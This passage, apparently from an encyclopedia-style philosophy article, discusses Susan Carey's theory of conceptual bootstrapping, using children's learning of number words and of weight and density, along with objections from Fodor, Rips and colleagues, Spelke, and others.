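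| Stage | Asked for "one" | Asked for "two" | Asked for "three" | Asked for "six" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows "one" | 1 | 2 or more | 2 or more | 2 or more |
| Knows "two" | 1 | 2 | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| Knows "three" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| Understands counting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

(The table is idealised, since real children make mistakes.)

At about three and a half or four years old, after learning "four", children begin to give the right number for any word they can count to, instead of learning "five" and "six" one at a time. Carey explains the sequence as follows.

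1. The child memorises the list. Each word has a place in it and no other meaning, so the list is what Carey calls a *placeholder structure*.
2. She attaches "one" to a mental model of a set with a single member, and "two" to a model of a set with two members. The word "two" applies to any set whose members she can pair off with those in the model. She does the same for "three" and "four", which is as far as her ability to track objects will take her.
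3. She notices that these four words are also the first four words of the list.
4. She compares the two orders. In the list, "three" comes just after "two". Among sets, a set of three is a set of two with one more thing in it.
5. She concludes that each step along the list means one more thing, including the steps beyond "four". So "five" is for sets with one more member than "four".

Comparing the two orders supports the child as the walls of a chimney support a climber. The counting list provides an exact order that goes well past four, and the small sets provide a connection to things in the world.

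Adults, too, can learn how concepts are related before they learn what each one means. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* gives the example of statistics students, who can learn that *alpha* and the *critical value* move in opposite directions before they know what either one is.

### Whether "seven" is a new concept

Carey answers Fodor by denying his first two premises. Animals learn a great deal without testing hypotheses. A rat that feels sick once after eating a new food will avoid that food from then on. Memorising a list doesn't involve hypotheses either, and it gives the child new symbols that aren't built from old concepts.

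The last step, in which the child concludes that the next word means one more, looks much like a hypothesis. But it contains only ideas like "next word" and "one more thing", so she can form it without already having the concept of seven. Carey thinks the general concept of "one more than" is implicit in a three-year-old's skill at counting, and is not something the child could express.

A computer model gives a different account of the same step. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, gave a program some basic operations, such as recognising sets of one, two or three things, removing a thing from a set and moving to the next word in the list. The program combined these into rules and judged each rule by its simplicity and its fit with examples. It went through stages like the children's, and then switched to a rule that works for every word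 on its list:

- If the set has one member, say "one".
- Otherwise, take one member away, find the word for the set that is left, and say the next word.

For a set of four, the rule removes members until one is left, assigns "one" to what remains, and then moves three steps along the list to "four".

Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield, psychologists who had already criticised Carey, replied in 2013 that this isn't bootstrapping in her sense. The program only recombined the operations it started with, as Fodor said all learners do. That seems right, but it doesn't support Fodor's conclusion that concepts like "seven" are innate. If children learn as the program does, they build the meaning of "seven" from simpler parts, so his third premise is false for that word. If they learn as Carey describes, his second premise is false.

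Rey objects that a child can possess a concept before it is manifest (available for use in thought). On his view, learning only makes the concept manifest. Carey replies that if "possess" means only that the child could come to use the concept one day, then everybody already possesses every concept they will ever have. Nobody disputes that, and the question for psychologists is what a child can think now.

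Carey accepts the third premise for words like "tiger", and she thinks these words are easier to learn. The child already has a general idea of a kind of thing in nature. When she sees a tiger and hears the word, she can coin a new symbol that means "the same kind as that", and she can later revise everything she believes about tigers.

### Twins who count in a circle

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who know the counting list up to "nine". Both conclude that the next word always means one more thing. Fran then learns to go on with "ten" and "eleven". Jan's parent misleads her by teaching her to say "none" after "nine" and then start again at "one". Shown eleven cookies, Fran says "eleven" and Jan says "one". Jan also says "one" for 21 cookies.

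Jan follows the same rule as Fran, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her system has only ten numbers, and it goes round like the hours on a clock. The leap leaves open what comes next, so it can't be what gives children the concept of the natural numbers.

Rips and colleagues point out that children have no difficulty learning the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. They use this to answer the objection that children would reject a system that uses one word for both one cookie and eleven.

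Three extra conditions would rule out Jan's system and others like it. There is a first number, which doesn't come after any other. Two different numbers never have the same next number. And every number in the sequence can be reached from the first by repeatedly moving to the next. But these are the axioms the mathematician Richard Dedekind used to define the natural numbers in 1888, so a child who knew them would already have the concept and wouldn't need the bootstrap.

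Carey largely accepts the conclusion in her reply, *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (2008). She regards learning to count as the first of several bootstrapping episodes on the way to the natural numbers, and claims only that it gives meaning to the words on the child's finite list. In a later episode, the child connects those words with a sense of approximate quantity. Carey also thinks the meaning of "seven" depends on both its place in the list and the sets the child can apply it to.

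The philosopher Jacob Beck defended Carey's account in 2017. He argued that constraints on how symbols are processed, some inside the mind and some outside it, can give an empty symbol a new role even if the learner does not represent them. A memorised list is an outside constraint, because it settles which word comes after "six" whether or not the child knows why. On this account, the twins differ because they were taught different lists, and neither needs to consider the other's system and reject it.

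Rips and colleagues had anticipated a related reply, that their puzzle is just the familiar problem that any evidence fits more than one generalisation. They answered that neither twin has heard of "ten" or of going back to "none", so "the next word" after "nine" has no meaning for them yet, and they aren't choosing between two systems.

This objection defeats the claim that the leap supplies the natural numbers, but it is much weaker against the claim about "seven". The twins agree about every collection of up to nine things, and each can now pick out sets of exactly seven, which she couldn't do before.

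### One leap or many steps

Carey argues that the leap is a change of concept, not just a new skill, mainly because children's results are consistent across tests. A child who knows only "two" on the fish test also fails other tests with larger numbers. She can't estimate the size of a larger set and doesn't know which number word applies when one thing is added to a set of five. Carey reports that children who pass one of these tests pass them all.

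In a 2008 experiment, Barbara Sarnecka and Carey put five toys in a box, told the child there were five, added one or two more, and asked whether there were now six or seven. Only children who understood counting did better than chance. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), Carey cites this result against her critics but concedes that she had underestimated younger children, some of whom already know that words later in the counting list go with bigger sets, even though they haven't worked out counting.

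Later studies suggest that the leap is smaller than it seemed. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who pass the fish test fail the box test, even with numbers they can count to. Those who could count highest did best. Pierina Cheung, Barner and a colleague reported in 2017 that children don't extend the rule to all numbers until around the age of five and a half or six, roughly two years after they learn to count out a set. So some children who can fetch six fish may only have learned to count and stop at the word they were asked for.

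The fish test isn't perfectly reliable. In 2022 Elisabet Marchand and colleagues gave it to young children twice in one session. The two sets of results agreed well overall but very poorly at some stages.

Later research has supported the order of the stages more strongly than the idea of a sudden leap. Children of the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian rainforest, also learn the first three or four number words one by one before they understand counting, though at considerably later ages. This suggests that the stages come from the way people learn number words and don't depend on American preschools.

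Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination*, doubts that children get number concepts by mapping a list of counting words they don't yet understand onto sets. According to Carey's reply, Spelke thinks children may combine the ability to track small sets with the sense of approximate quantity without using the list. Carey asks why, in that case, people who have no such list don't do the same. Her examples are the Pirahã and the Mundurukú of the Amazon, and deaf people who grew up with only signs they had invented at home. Her reply is a strong argument that some public system of symbols is needed, but not that children use it in the way she describes.

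### Weight, volume and density

Number words are unusual because children can recite the list before they understand it. Carey's second main case is closer to Block's example of learning physics. Many schoolchildren have a single concept of heaviness where adults have separate concepts of an object's weight and the density of its material. They will say that a small piece of styrofoam weighs nothing.

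Children can't learn "density" before "weight", because density is weight divided by volume. They can't easily learn "weight" first either, because what they call weight is partly density. A curriculum by the psychologist Carol Smith teaches the two concepts together.

Students first try to explain things they can already describe, such as why bigger pieces of the same material give higher scale readings, and they model weight and volume with whole numbers. Then they work out the weights of very small things. Those who say that a grain of rice weighs 0 grams run into a contradiction, because they also agree that 50 grains weigh something. After that, students work with drawings of equal-sized boxes with dots spread evenly among them. A drawing with 8 dots in 4 boxes has two dots per box, and one with 12 dots in 4 boxes has three. Putting two copies of the first drawing side by side doubles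 the dots and the boxes, but there are still two dots per box.

Next, the students use the drawings to represent objects, with boxes for volume and dots for weight. They can now see how two things of the same size can differ in weight, and why cutting a block in half changes its weight but not its density. They can also state a rule for predicting what floats, which they couldn't do with their old concept.

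At first, "density equals weight divided by volume" means little more to children than "something equals something divided by something". The drawings give them one structure they understand, and handling and weighing real objects gives them another. Carey reports that children's progress in understanding fractions closely predicts their progress in understanding matter, and vice versa. Children who think that only whole numbers are numbers don't yet think of weight as something that every bit of matter has, however small.

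### How much has to come at once

In both of Carey's cases, the words that depend on one another form a small group. A child can't learn "five" without the rest of her number list, but she can learn it without "density", and the students can learn "density" without "marriage". Words outside the group keep their meanings while the learners work on it. Dummett's objection therefore doesn't count against the view that meanings depend on one another in clusters, and he allowed for such local dependence.

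Carey's cases give little support to strong holism. When a critic said that her account leads to a pernicious holism, Carey replied that only some parts of the conceptual system help to determine what a symbol means. For concepts learned by bootstrapping, she proposes that these parts are the relations in the placeholder structure that introduced them. The meaning of "seven" then depends on the order of the number words but not on the belief that seven is lucky.

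This could give molecularists the line they need between the connections that make up a word's meaning and those that don't. It appeals to how the learner acquired the word, so it doesn't rely on the notion of analyticity. But if one person learned "density" from the formula and another from watching things float, the word would have different meanings for them, even if they now agree about everything. Carey also grants that it doesn't cover ordinary words like "fence", which people don't learn as part of any such structure.

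If learners build new concepts from ones they already have, the order in which they meet the evidence should matter. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a program that stores the useful parts of its earlier solutions and reuses them, so it learns different concepts from the same evidence when the order changes. Order had a similar effect in experiments with 570 people. People who saw simple cases first could use what they had learned to work out a more complicated rule. Many who started with the complicated cases settled on a wrong rule, and often kept it after seeing the simple cases.
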